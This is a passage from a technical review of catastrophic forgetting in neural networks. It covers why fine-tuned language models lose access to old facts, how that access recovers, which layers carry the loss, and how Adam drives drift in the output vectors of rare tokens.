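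When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on both old groups declined slowly. When all the new answers came from the second half, accuracy on group B was mostly unaffected at first, but accuracy on group A collapsed well before the model had learned the new facts. Group A's accuracy then partly recovered, although the group never reappeared in training, and after that it declined slowly.

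The size of each phase depended on the architecture. In a transformer with only attention layers, accuracy on group A fell to a low of 12% during the collapse and was 29% after 1,200 steps. In a transformer that also had the usual feed-forward layers, it fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to about 75%.

The model must have kept the facts that returned, because nothing in the new data could have taught them. Palit and colleagues also found direct evidence of this at the lowest point of the collapse. When they compared only the answers in group A's half, the attention-only model still ranked the right one first for 86% of the facts, while guessing would have been right less than 2% of the time. So the old answers were mostly losing to answers from the other half.

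### Why old features move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built an associative memory, a network that stores pairs of keys and values. A key stands for a question, such as where a certain person comes from, and its value is the answer. The key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

The unit vector $\mu$ is the same for all facts, much as every question about a hometown uses similar words. The random unit vector $e_i$ belongs to one fact, like a person's name, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the key is shared. The network computes

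$$h_i = W_1 k_i , \qquad p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h_i}{\|h_i\|}\right) .$$

The features $h_i$ are a vector of $d$ numbers. The normalization step divides this vector by its length $\|h_i\|$, so that only its direction matters. The output layer $W_2$ then computes a score for each possible answer, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Training on $n$ new facts changes $W_1$, which the old facts also use. Let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of new fact $b$'s loss with respect to its features. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the features of an old fact $a$ move at the rate

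$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b \;\approx\; -\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the new facts' gradients. The inner product $k_b^\top k_a$ has the same role as the neural tangent kernel, because it sets how strongly training on one fact moves another. It is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts, since random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the simulations, which used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $d = 128$, the random remainder was typically about 0.08 and could have either sign. The old features therefore all move in nearly the same direction, which Palit and colleagues call the common shift.

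The direction of the shift depends on what the model's errors on the new facts have in common. At first, the model spreads its guesses about people it hasn't seen before over both halves of the possible answers. If every right answer is in the second half, all the errors push towards that half, while the pushes towards particular answers within it largely cancel. If the right answers come from both halves, the old features still move together almost as far, but the push towards either half is about ten times smaller.

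The shift also happens quickly. A new fact's own error enters its features with weight $1/n$, while the error common to all the new facts enters every fact's features with weight $\alpha$. With 128 new facts and $\alpha = 0.5$, the common error has 64 times the weight of a fact's own error, so the old facts can collapse before the model has learned much about any new person.

### How the shift hides an answer

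A simplified example shows how a model can stop giving an answer that its features still encode. Suppose an old fact's features have an individual part of length 1, which points to the right answer, and a shared part of length $s$, which favours every answer in the new half equally. After normalization, let the right answer score $10/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, each answer in the new half score $10s/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, and the other answers in the old half score 0.

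| Shared part $s$ | Right answer | Answers in the new half | Other answers in the old half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 0 |

At $s = 2$, the model answers from the wrong half, but the right answer still scores higher than every other answer in its own half. Palit and colleagues' simulated memory behaved similarly. At the lowest point of the collapse, it recalled 17% of group A's facts but still ranked the right answer first within the old half for 93% of the group's facts.

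The rotation example from the image sequences involved the same kind of failure, where the features still separate the classes but no longer match the output layer. In that example, though, later training did not rotate the features back.

### Why normalization withdraws the shift

The shift goes away because it stops helping with the new facts. When training begins, a new fact's individual part points strongly to a wrong answer. Normalization fixes the total length, so a larger shared part shrinks the individual part and weakens the wrong answer.

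Once the model has learned the new fact, the fact's individual part points to the right answer. The shared part favours all the answers in the new half equally, so it doesn't separate them, and it weakens the individual part. With the numbers in the table, reducing $s$ from 2 to 1 would raise the right answer's lead over the other answers in that half from 4.5 to 7.1. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the shared part. The old facts share the same direction in $W_1$, so the shift shrinks in their features too.

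The same reasoning can be written as an equation. Suppose each new fact has a shared part of length $s$ and an individual part of length $\sigma$. Its margin, meaning the right answer's score minus the average score under the model's current prediction, is

$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{s\,\gamma_{sh} + \sigma\,\gamma_{ind}}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}} ,$$

where $\gamma_{sh}$ and $\gamma_{ind}$ are the margins that the shared and individual directions would give per unit of length. Gradient descent changes $s$ in proportion to the derivative of this margin, with the current prediction held fixed:

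$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{sh} - s\,\gamma_{ind})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} .$$

Early in training, $\gamma_{sh}$ is positive and $\gamma_{ind}$ is negative, so both terms make $s$ grow. Soon the model's guesses are all in the right half, and $\gamma_{sh}$ falls to nearly zero. When the individual parts start to point to the right answers, $\gamma_{ind}$ becomes positive and $s$ shrinks. Without normalization, the equation is $\dot s = \alpha\,\gamma_{sh}$, and nothing reduces the shift. The full theory, which lets $s$ and $\sigma$ differ between new facts, predicted the measured shift to within 2% of its range, with and without normalization.

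Recovery is incomplete for two reasons. Both margins approach zero as the new facts' errors disappear, so the pull fades before the shift is fully gone. The output layer also learns a bias towards the new half, which normalization doesn't reverse. Freezing the output layer raised recovered accuracy only from 56% to 61%, so this bias was the smaller cause.

### Why individual facts keep eroding

The approximation $k_b^\top k_a \approx \alpha$ leaves out the random part of the overlap, which differs for each pair of facts. It moves each old fact's features in their own direction. If $\varepsilon_a$ is the movement of fact $a$ relative to the average old fact, and $\bar e$ is the average of the old facts' individual vectors, then

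$$\dot\varepsilon_a = -\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha}}{n}\sum_b k_b^\top (e_a - \bar e)\,\delta_b .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\varepsilon_a$, so nothing pushes the features back to where they were. Their movement accumulates as long as the new facts produce errors. Each update is small, but the accumulated updates eventually scramble the features that distinguish one old fact from another.

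The drift also affected which wrong answers the simulated memory returned. When it got an old fact wrong, it returned the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

Palit and colleagues then removed each ingredient of the model in turn:

| Version | What happened to group A |
|---|---|
| Complete model | Collapse, partial recovery, slow erosion |
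| Less shared structure in the keys | Slower collapse, and eventually only gradual forgetting |
| New answers from both halves | Gradual forgetting only |
| No normalization | Collapse without recovery |

Replacing normalization with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, also left the collapse permanent. The full sequence therefore needs all three ingredients in this model.

Another experiment removed the shared part of each update during training. This prevented the collapse, and the model still learned the new facts. After 5,000 steps, however, it recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% after ordinary training, so keeping the old facts accessible early on did not protect them from erosion.

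Replay had a similar limit. Mixing 16 of group A's 128 facts into every batch raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. A few old examples can counter a shift that affects all the old facts, but they provide little information about changes specific to any other fact.

### Subtracting the shift from trained transformers

The associative memory was built with its three ingredients, so Palit and colleagues checked whether the transformers behaved the same way. For each attribute, they averaged the change in the model's output scores over the old facts in group A and subtracted the average from every fact's scores. In the attention-only transformer, this removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, it raised accuracy at the lowest point from 53% to 99%.

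This is strong evidence that the model still held the facts. The correction is one list of score changes per attribute, applied identically to 2,000 people, so it can't contain information about who comes from where. That information must come from the fine-tuned model.

The common shift caused only part of the collapse. When the researchers kept the average change but removed everything specific to each fact, accuracy fell less than it had in the real model. The common shift left the old answers barely ahead of competing ones, and the changes specific to each fact put many of them behind.

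They also located the shift by restoring one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. In the attention-only transformer, the weights that write information into the features accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine which earlier words to attend to accounted for 11%. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, the shift was split about equally between those layers and the attention weights that write information.

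As the theory predicts, recovery began at a certain stage of learning rather than after a fixed number of steps. In the attention-only model, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point in recall of the old facts anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return.

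Higher learning rates deepened the collapse. Some of the extra forgetting that other experiments found at high rates may therefore have been loss of access, particularly if the researchers tested the model before it had finished learning the new task.

### Removing one direction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues next fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. The old facts were 422 simple statements about things like companies and citizenship, chosen because the model already knew them. It answered 87% correctly in the form used for the test. The new facts shared no answers with the old ones. Some described invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, nationalities and languages. The rest gave the manufacturers of real products that the model hadn't known.

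During the first 30 steps, accuracy on the old facts rose to about 93%, although the training data included none of them. The model initially gave 54 wrong answers. In 47 of these cases, it ranked the right answer above every other possible answer but produced a continuation that wasn't an answer. Training on documents that state facts corrected many of these errors, so fine-tuning can evidently improve access to knowledge as well as reduce it.

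Accuracy then fell with both kinds of new fact. It partly recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the new questions hint at their answers. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so the shared direction soon stops being useful. With cars, the name suggests the carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model and training never removes it. This explanation is less certain than the one for the synthetic memory, because the two datasets also differ in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

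There was no single question format to average the shift over, so they looked for it in the weights. They split the total change to each of the 112 weight matrices in the model's main layers into directions of different strength, much as in the analysis of intruder dimensions. They then removed the strongest direction from each and tested the edited model without further training.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, before edit | Old facts, after edit | New facts, before edit | New facts, after edit |
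|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. By step 400, the edit had restored about two-thirds of the accuracy lost after training on invented people and three-quarters of the accuracy lost after training on real products. Most of the loss was therefore reversible, even when continued training never brought the old facts back.

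The edit also removed much of what the model had just learned, so it could have merely undone some of the training. To check, the researchers compared each edited model with the ordinary model at the point in training when it had the same accuracy on the new products. At 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the ordinary model recalled 73%. The edited models also did better at the other two accuracy levels reported.

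This edit is also hard to treat as a recovery test because finding the direction to remove requires the original weights, and removing part of the change moves the model partly back towards them. Removing the whole change would restore every old fact without showing what the fine-tuned weights had kept. The edit does show that the damage was concentrated in a small part of the update, about 15% of its squared size in a typical matrix. But it is weaker evidence that the facts were still present than either the score correction in the synthetic transformers or the facts that returned while training continued.

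Undoing a change after training doesn't always reverse forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) edited the parts of the output layer that had drifted, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

### The same pattern on ordinary text

Loss of access also occurs with tasks that don't involve invented facts. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, trained models from three families to label the sentiment of short texts and then to classify news by topic. They split the loss on the old task into two parts:

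$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x,\, S) \;-\; \log p(S \mid x) ,$$

where $S$ is the set of old answers. The first part measures confusion among the old answers, and the second measures how much probability has leaked to other tokens.

Suppose a model first gives probabilities of 0.6 to the right label and 0.3 to the wrong one, and later gives them 0.04 and 0.01. Its preference for the right label has improved from 2:1 to 4:1, yet its total loss has risen from 0.51 to 3.22, which looks like severe forgetting. The loss rises entirely because of leakage, as the probability of outputs other than these two labels has grown from 0.1 to 0.95.

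Ruscio and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real models. Leakage rose in all 18 runs, while confusion among the old answers fell in 16. In the three Pythia runs where the new task used different labels, the model gave no correct sentiment labels by the end. When the researchers compared only the two old labels, the model ranked the right one higher in 63%, 78% and 81% of cases. Guessing would score 50%, so 63% is only modestly better than chance. The ability to recognise sentiment may also have come from pretraining, so the test doesn't establish that the models kept what they had learned from the first task.

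They traced part of the leakage to the optimiser. Adam bases each update on a running average of the current and earlier gradients. In all 13 runs that they reconstructed step by step, the earlier gradients on balance pushed probability away from the old answers, while the current gradient pushed it back. Clearing the stored gradients partway through training lowered the final loss on the old task in the longer runs, mainly because the old answers regained probability. Palit and colleagues' theory assumes gradient descent without a running average, so Adam's use of earlier gradients is an additional cause.

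### Disputes over what recovery shows

One objection to recovery tests is that retraining may rebuild knowledge instead of revealing it. Zheng and colleagues' main experiment largely avoids this problem, because birthdays and employers drawn at random can't be inferred from other people's. The objection is stronger when the retraining and test items overlap, or when training on one helps the model learn the other. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) is a borderline case. Researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with about a billion parameters on 100 documents, repeating them in the same order five times. The loss on a document rose as training moved on to others, then began to fall before that document came round again. But the model had already trained on each document in earlier rounds, and it had repeated chances to learn from the fixed order.

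Zucchet and colleagues interpreted a similar collapse as erasure. They trained a language model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new people, and its accuracy on the original people fell sharply within a few hundred steps. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network with no attention layers behaved similarly. They concluded that the new facts had corrupted the stored ones. Replaying data about people from pretraining partly restored the old facts, but it may have taught some of them again.

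Neither observation rules out loss of access. Palit and colleagues' associative memory has no attention layers, and in their transformers the weights that determine which words to attend to carried little of the common shift, yet many of the facts survived. Zucchet also co-wrote that later paper, which describes the early collapse as a loss of access and only the slower decline as erosion.

The later theory doesn't fully explain the earlier experiments. Zheng and colleagues drew the details of old and new people from the same lists, but in Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers spread over the same range as the old ones caused only a gradual decline, not a collapse. Zheng and colleagues also trained on 20,000 new people instead of 500 and taught the question format in a separate stage, and either difference might matter. Palit and colleagues suggest only that the common shift may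 be one form of the misalignment that Zheng and colleagues described.

Invented facts are also much simpler than most of what a language model knows, because each has one right answer and a researcher can list them all. Solving a mathematical problem takes many steps, any of which might fail, and there is no equivalent test to ranking answers within one half. Even for facts, the details matter a great deal, since in the experiment with real products, changing the kind of new fact was enough to stop the old ones from returning.

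Whether knowledge is erased or hidden may make no difference to someone using the model. A model that answers 12% of questions correctly is no more useful to them just because it ranks the right answers highly among candidates they can't see. Some recoveries also require old training data or the original weights, which most users don't have. The distinction matters more to a developer, who may be able to restore hidden knowledge with a small amount of retraining but would have to teach erased knowledge again in full.

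### Evidence of true erasure

The 4% of answers that Zheng and colleagues couldn't recover by the end of training may have been erased, but a different retraining set might have brought some of them back. Palit and colleagues' third phase is better evidence of erasure. In the simulated memory, removing the shared part of the update restored every old fact at the bottom of the collapse, but the share it could restore fell with further training, to 91% after about 1,000 steps. Replaying other old facts barely slowed this decline, and the theory explains why nothing reverses it.

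How much knowledge appears to have eroded depends on the recovery method. After 1,200 steps, removing the strongest direction from each weight change gave an old-fact accuracy of 37% in the attention-only transformer and 88% in the one with feed-forward layers. These figures are lower limits on what survived, because by then the strongest direction no longer closely matched the common shift. Palit and colleagues didn't retrain the eroded models on half of the old facts and test them on the other half, so their results aren't comparable with Zheng and colleagues' 96%.

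The strongest case for unavoidable erasure comes from models with no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would give this model a capacity of 1.5 to 3 megabytes. In their Spanish experiments, a strong penalty on changed predictions kept small or heavily pretrained models from reaching the target loss even after 100 passes through the data. With a weak penalty, these models reached the target loss but forgot severely.

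Marek and colleagues didn't run a recovery test on these models, but the penalty provides some of the same evidence. It corrects the model's predictions on old text throughout training, so it should repair any loss of access as soon as it appears. If the model still can't improve in one language without getting worse in the other, the two languages are most likely competing for the same limited storage.

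## Freezing experiments: which parts of the network carry the loss

Freezing experiments repeat the training with one group of weights held at its old values, to find which weight changes stop a model from giving an answer it still stores. Recovery tests can show that the answer is still there, but they don't identify those changes.

### Why movement is a poor guide

A layer can change a lot without causing forgetting, so the simpler approach of checking which layers changed most can be misleading. Suppose a model's answer is $ax_1 + bx_2$, and $x_2$ is zero for every old input. Changing $b$ from 0 to 10 affects none of the old answers, but changing $a$ by 0.1 affects nearly all of them.

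Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, constructed such a case with image features. They rotated the features of a new task's images until they no longer overlapped with those of the old task. Training on the new task then changed the final layer's weights considerably without causing any forgetting.

Freezing tests the effect of a change directly. If $F_{ref}$ is the forgetting after ordinary training and $F_{frozen}$ is the forgetting when one group of weights stays fixed, the share of forgetting that the freeze removes is

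$$1 - \frac{F_{frozen}}{F_{ref}} .$$

These shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose two groups each lower an old answer's score by 1, and the loss is the square of the total drop. Together they cause a loss of 4. Freezing either one leaves a loss of 1, so each freeze removes 75% of the forgetting. A share can also be negative, because the remaining weights may change more to compensate for the frozen ones.

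Freezing many weights can reduce forgetting no matter where they are in the network. A good experiment therefore compares freezing one part with freezing the same number of weights elsewhere. It also checks that the model still learned the new task.

### Image networks: the layers near the output

Ramasesh and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on five classes of small photographs and then on five others. They used CKA to compare each layer's features before and after the second task. The layers near the input hardly changed, while those near the output changed a lot.

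Freezing the lowest layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. This shows that those layers didn't need to change, but not which layers caused the forgetting. To find out, the researchers reset some layers of the fully trained network to their values from before the second task. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of lowest layers restored much less.

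The lower layers also kept useful information about the old classes. In one network, a ResNet, accuracy on the first task fell from 77% to 59%. A new linear classifier with access to every layer's features reached 76%, and it relied more on the earlier layers than one trained before the forgetting. The same test on an untrained network gave only 42%, so having many features to choose from doesn't explain the recovery.

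*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* found a similar pattern in a network whose accuracy on its first task had fallen from 55% to zero. A new classifier trained on the final features reached 42%, while classifiers trained on the features of the first two blocks reached 67% and 66%.

### Which tasks interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that task similarity had apparently contradictory effects on forgetting. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less when the next task was about objects than when it was about animals. But when the first task included both animals and objects, the network forgot more about the classes that resembled the new task.

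They explained this with a model in which the features stay fixed and only the final weights change. In this model, as in Doan and colleagues' analysis, training on a new task changes the old task's outputs only if the two tasks overlap and the network still makes errors on the new one. Forgetting is therefore worst when the tasks are moderately similar.

The first task determines how much the features overlap. A network trained only on objects isn't trained to represent animals differently, so an animal task interferes with it strongly, whereas a network trained on both has learned to separate them. To test this, the researchers blended the images and labels of a new task with those of the old one in different proportions. The network forgot most at intermediate blends. Evron and colleagues later proved a similar result for linear regression.

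### Language models: freezing the bottom layers

Zheng and colleagues found that the layers at the other end of the network mattered. In their experiment with invented biographies, ordinary training on questions about new people left accuracy on the old questions at 11%. They repeated it with the input layer and the bottom layers frozen:

| Training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
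|---|---|---|
| All weights | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 8 frozen, stopped early | 42.5 | 99.9 |
| Bottom 7 frozen, stopped early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| All weights, with 20% of the old data replayed | 76.9 | 99.9 |

The models with frozen layers learned the new facts just as well, so weaker learning can't explain why they forgot less. But replay preserved far more than freezing did, so much of the lost access must have come from changes in the layers that stayed trainable.

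Zheng and colleagues chose to freeze the bottom layers after measuring the directions in which the weights moved. During the first 150 steps of training on the new people, the weights moved largely along the directions in which they had moved when the model learned to answer questions. Later they moved nearly perpendicular to those directions, especially in the bottom layers. The resulting changes in the features also seemed to start in the bottom layers and build up through the network.

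They supported this with a limit on the total change in the features of a simplified linear network:

$$\|\tilde X^L - X^L\| \le L\,\epsilon_\Delta\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\|X^0\| ,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $\delta$ limits the size of each layer's weights and $\epsilon_\Delta$ limits how far they move. Freezing some layers lowers the limit, but every layer contributes to it equally. The formula therefore gives no reason to freeze the bottom layers rather than the top ones, and the argument for the bottom layers depends on the measurements.

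Results on other tasks varied with how much the model had to learn. Freezing three layers raised the final TRACE score from 47.4% to 53.2%. In a sequence of edits that taught the model new facts, freezing one layer after the first task raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

### Language models: the output vectors of rare tokens

The output layer of a language model has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Gu and Feng (2020), in *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, found early evidence that changes to these vectors contribute to forgetting. They trained translation models on general text, mostly news, then froze one part at a time while training them on a specialised domain such as law. Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting without making the specialised translations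 worse, while freezing any other single part had little effect.

Han and colleagues located the problem more precisely. They trained six language models, with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay. They chose each model's learning rate based on how well the model learned Korean, and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and computer code.

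They divided the weights into input vectors, output vectors and the body (everything between them). They split each group into three bands by the typical size of the weights' gradients, and froze one band at a time. As a control, they froze an equal number of weights elsewhere, again starting with those that had the smallest gradients.

The table gives the percentage of forgetting that each freeze removed. The second column shows how freezing the low-gradient output weights changed the amount of Korean learned.

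| Model | Low-gradient output weights | Change in learning | As many input weights | As many body weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | +5.2 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | +0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | +1.6 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | +4.4 | n/a | 12.3 |

Qwen uses the same vectors for input and output, so the researchers couldn't freeze them separately. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, broke down at its chosen learning rate, and no band freeze helped. At a tenth of Qwen's learning rate, freezing the same kind of output weights removed 69% of Pythia-160M's forgetting.

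The controls are strong evidence that the number of output weights doesn't fully explain their effect, but they don't show that these weights account for most of the forgetting. In the same experiment, freezing the most influential band of body weights removed 27% to 57% of the forgetting, more than freezing the output weights did in four of the five models. It also reduced new learning by 9% to 41%. The output weights stand out because freezing them didn't reduce new learning.

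Freezing body weights doesn't always impair learning much, either. In OLMo-2-1B, freezing those with the largest gradients reduced forgetting by 25.5% and learning by only 1%. So the division between weights that cause forgetting and weights that support learning is less clear than Han and colleagues suggest.

### Counting the missing words

Most of the low-gradient output weights belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the new text. Han and colleagues measure this with vocabulary deficiency, the percentage of positions in held-out text from the old domains where the correct next token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new corpus. The calculation needs only token counts, so a developer can do it before training.

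Forgetting, measured in nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms), rose with deficiency in all three models tested on several kinds of text:

| New text | Deficiency, Pythia | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B | Deficiency, Qwen | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
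| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

A rise of 0.657 nats roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the right token.

The jump for Korean comes partly from its learning rate, which was about three times higher than the rate for code. When Han and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on code at the Korean rate, it forgot 0.325 nats, which shrank the gap from eightfold to twofold. The old text used for testing also differed slightly between rows. Three kinds of text are too few to establish a general law. The measure was also less successful at comparing different models: across ten combinations of model and text, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the threshold of 0.7 that the researchers had set in advance.

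### How a tiny gradient becomes a full step

Let $h$ be the model's features, $w_t$ the output vector of token $t$ and $p_t$ the probability that the model gives to that token. If the correct token is $y$, the gradient of the loss for each output vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A training step moves the correct token's vector towards $h$ and every other token's vector away from it.

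A common token is sometimes correct, so training pushes its vector in both directions. If a token never appears in the new text, training only pushes its vector away, and does so at every position in the corpus. Each push is tiny because the model already gives the token a very low probability, but the direction stays much the same because the features of different inputs have a lot in common.

Plain gradient descent would turn a tiny gradient into a tiny step. In Palit and colleagues' associative memory, which used plain gradient descent, the output vectors of the old answers barely changed, and the forgetting came mainly from the common shift of the old features. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, behaves differently. It changes each weight by

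$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} ,$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the weight's gradients, $\hat v$ is a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is always $g$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = |g|$, so the size of the step is

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon} .$$

For a gradient of $10^{-6}$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, Adam's step is 99% of the learning rate, compared with a millionth under plain gradient descent. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-4}$, Adam's step falls to about 1%. A gradient that keeps changing sign gets a small step even if it is large, because its values cancel in $\hat m$. Adam's step therefore depends more on a gradient's consistency than on its size, and the gradients of absent tokens are very consistent.

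Han and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In four runs, the vectors of absent tokens moved 2.5 to 5 times as far as those of common tokens. A single shared direction accounted for 66% to 81% of their movement, compared with 3% to 13% for common tokens. Input vectors don't have this problem because they receive a gradient only when their token appears. In the models with separate input vectors, 35% to 51% of the input weights received no gradient during training.

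*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) provides independent evidence for Adam's part in this. The gradients in the formula above sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent can't change the average output vector. For example, if the correct token has a probability of 0.98 and two others have 0.01 each, the three gradients are $-0.02h$, $0.01h$ and $0.01h$. Adam breaks this balance because it rescales each gradient separately. If it turned all three into steps of equal size, one vector would move towards $h$ and two away from it, and the average would shift.

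They then pretrained language models with a version of Adam that uses the same $\hat v$ for every token. In models with 125 to 760 million parameters, the length of the average vector fell from 63–82% of a typical vector's length to 1–3%. These experiments show that Adam's rescaling can move a whole vocabulary's vectors together, but they didn't measure forgetting.

### Slowing only the output layer

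The formula suggests a simple test, which is to raise $\epsilon$ only for the output layer. At $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, the median output weight's step in Han and colleagues' runs would shrink to less than a thousandth of its original size. If the same change were applied to the body, the median weight's step there would shrink to between a twentieth and a third of its original size, because its gradients are hundreds of times larger.

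Raising $\epsilon$ in this way removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting after Korean training in seven models from four families, with up to 12 billion parameters. The models learned Korean as well as they did without the change, or slightly better. This range overstates how reliable the result was for Pythia-410M. Its average reduction in forgetting was 43.8% over three runs but 32.7% over six, and in the runs where the change helped least, the model also learned less Korean.

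Most of these results are measured in loss, so Han and colleagues also tested Pythia-6.9B on five benchmarks of language and common sense after training it on mathematics with 1% replay. The model's average score fell from 65.9% to 62.7% with the usual $\epsilon$, and to 65.4% with a higher $\epsilon$, which they raised by less than before.

Other ways of slowing the output layer worked about as well. Freezing the vectors of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times gave almost the same reduction in most models, as did updating a token's vector only when the token appeared in the current batch. Cutting the learning rate for Qwen's shared vectors to a tenth removed 67.5% of the forgetting in one set of runs. These results show that the movement of the output vectors matters, but they don't by themselves show that Adam is the cause, because the other methods would slow the vectors under any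 optimiser. Training the same models with plain gradient descent would be a more direct test.

Another control tested whether it matters which vectors are frozen or only how many. With 1% replay, freezing a random 96.6% of Qwen's vectors removed 66.4% of the forgetting, and freezing the rarest 96.6% removed 68.2%. But the random freeze reduced new learning by 4.4%, while freezing the rarest vectors reduced it by only 0.2%. The main benefit of choosing rare tokens was therefore that the model could still update the tokens it needed for Korean.

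### Training the output layer with LoRA

LoRA usually leaves the output layer frozen, which could explain part of its reputation for causing less forgetting. Han and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B with Korean text. With the output layer frozen, forgetting was 0.121 nats with rank-16 LoRA. Training the output layer too raised it 23-fold to 2.820, and raising $\epsilon$ for that layer reduced it to 0.252. Qwen shares its input and output vectors, so they repeated the test on TinyLlama, which keeps them separate. Forgetting rose 16-fold there.

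These increases are large partly because the learning rate was ten times higher than in full fine-tuning. At that rate, much of LoRA's protection came from the low-rank limit on the body, as well as from the frozen output layer. When TinyLlama's output layer was frozen and all its other weights were trained without LoRA, forgetting reached 5.13 nats, compared with 0.06 for LoRA with the same layer frozen.

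### Why editing the vectors afterwards fails

Han and colleagues tested whether the drift of rare tokens' vectors causes the loss by reversing it after training. Undoing the vectors' shared movement recovered less than 5% of the forgetting, and removing it completely left forgetting almost unchanged while damaging what the model had learned of Korean. When they kept the shared movement and removed all other changes to the same vectors, forgetting rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

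They conclude that the model adapted to the drift during training. On this view, the smaller, individual changes in the vectors compensate for the large shared one, so undoing either part alone upsets the balance. That would explain why slowing the vectors during training works and editing them later doesn't. They looked for similar compensation in the body of the network, but the evidence didn't meet the threshold they had set in advance.

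Moving every weight part of the way back to its original value recovered old abilities but lost some of the new learning. In a Qwen model trained with 1% replay, this reversed 11% of the forgetting while losing 1% of the new learning, and 81% while losing 30%.

### When the new data use familiar words

The output layer mattered much less when the new data were ordinary English. Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers, and its Korean counterpart, KoAlpaca. The table gives the percentage of forgetting removed, with the change in new learning in brackets. The ranges cover all three models, except in the third row, which omits Qwen because of its shared vectors.

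| Intervention | English instructions | Korean instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze feed-forward layers | 28 to 45 (−15 to −4) | 8 to 48 (−26 to −16) |
| Freeze attention layers | 7 to 17 (−2 to −1) | 16 to 43 (−1 to 0) |
| Freeze output layer | 0 to 3 (−1 to 0) | −4 to −2 (+1 to +3) |
| Raise $\epsilon$ for the output layer | 6 to 15 (−1 to 0) | 30 to 43 (−1 to +6) |

With English instructions, most of the removable forgetting was in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Much of the new learning also happened in those layers. Raising $\epsilon$ throughout the body removed about a third of the forgetting in both models tested. It barely affected new learning in Qwen but reduced it by 6.7% in Pythia-1.4B. A body weight may support both old and new abilities, whereas the new data provides no useful training signal for the output vector of a token it doesn't contain.

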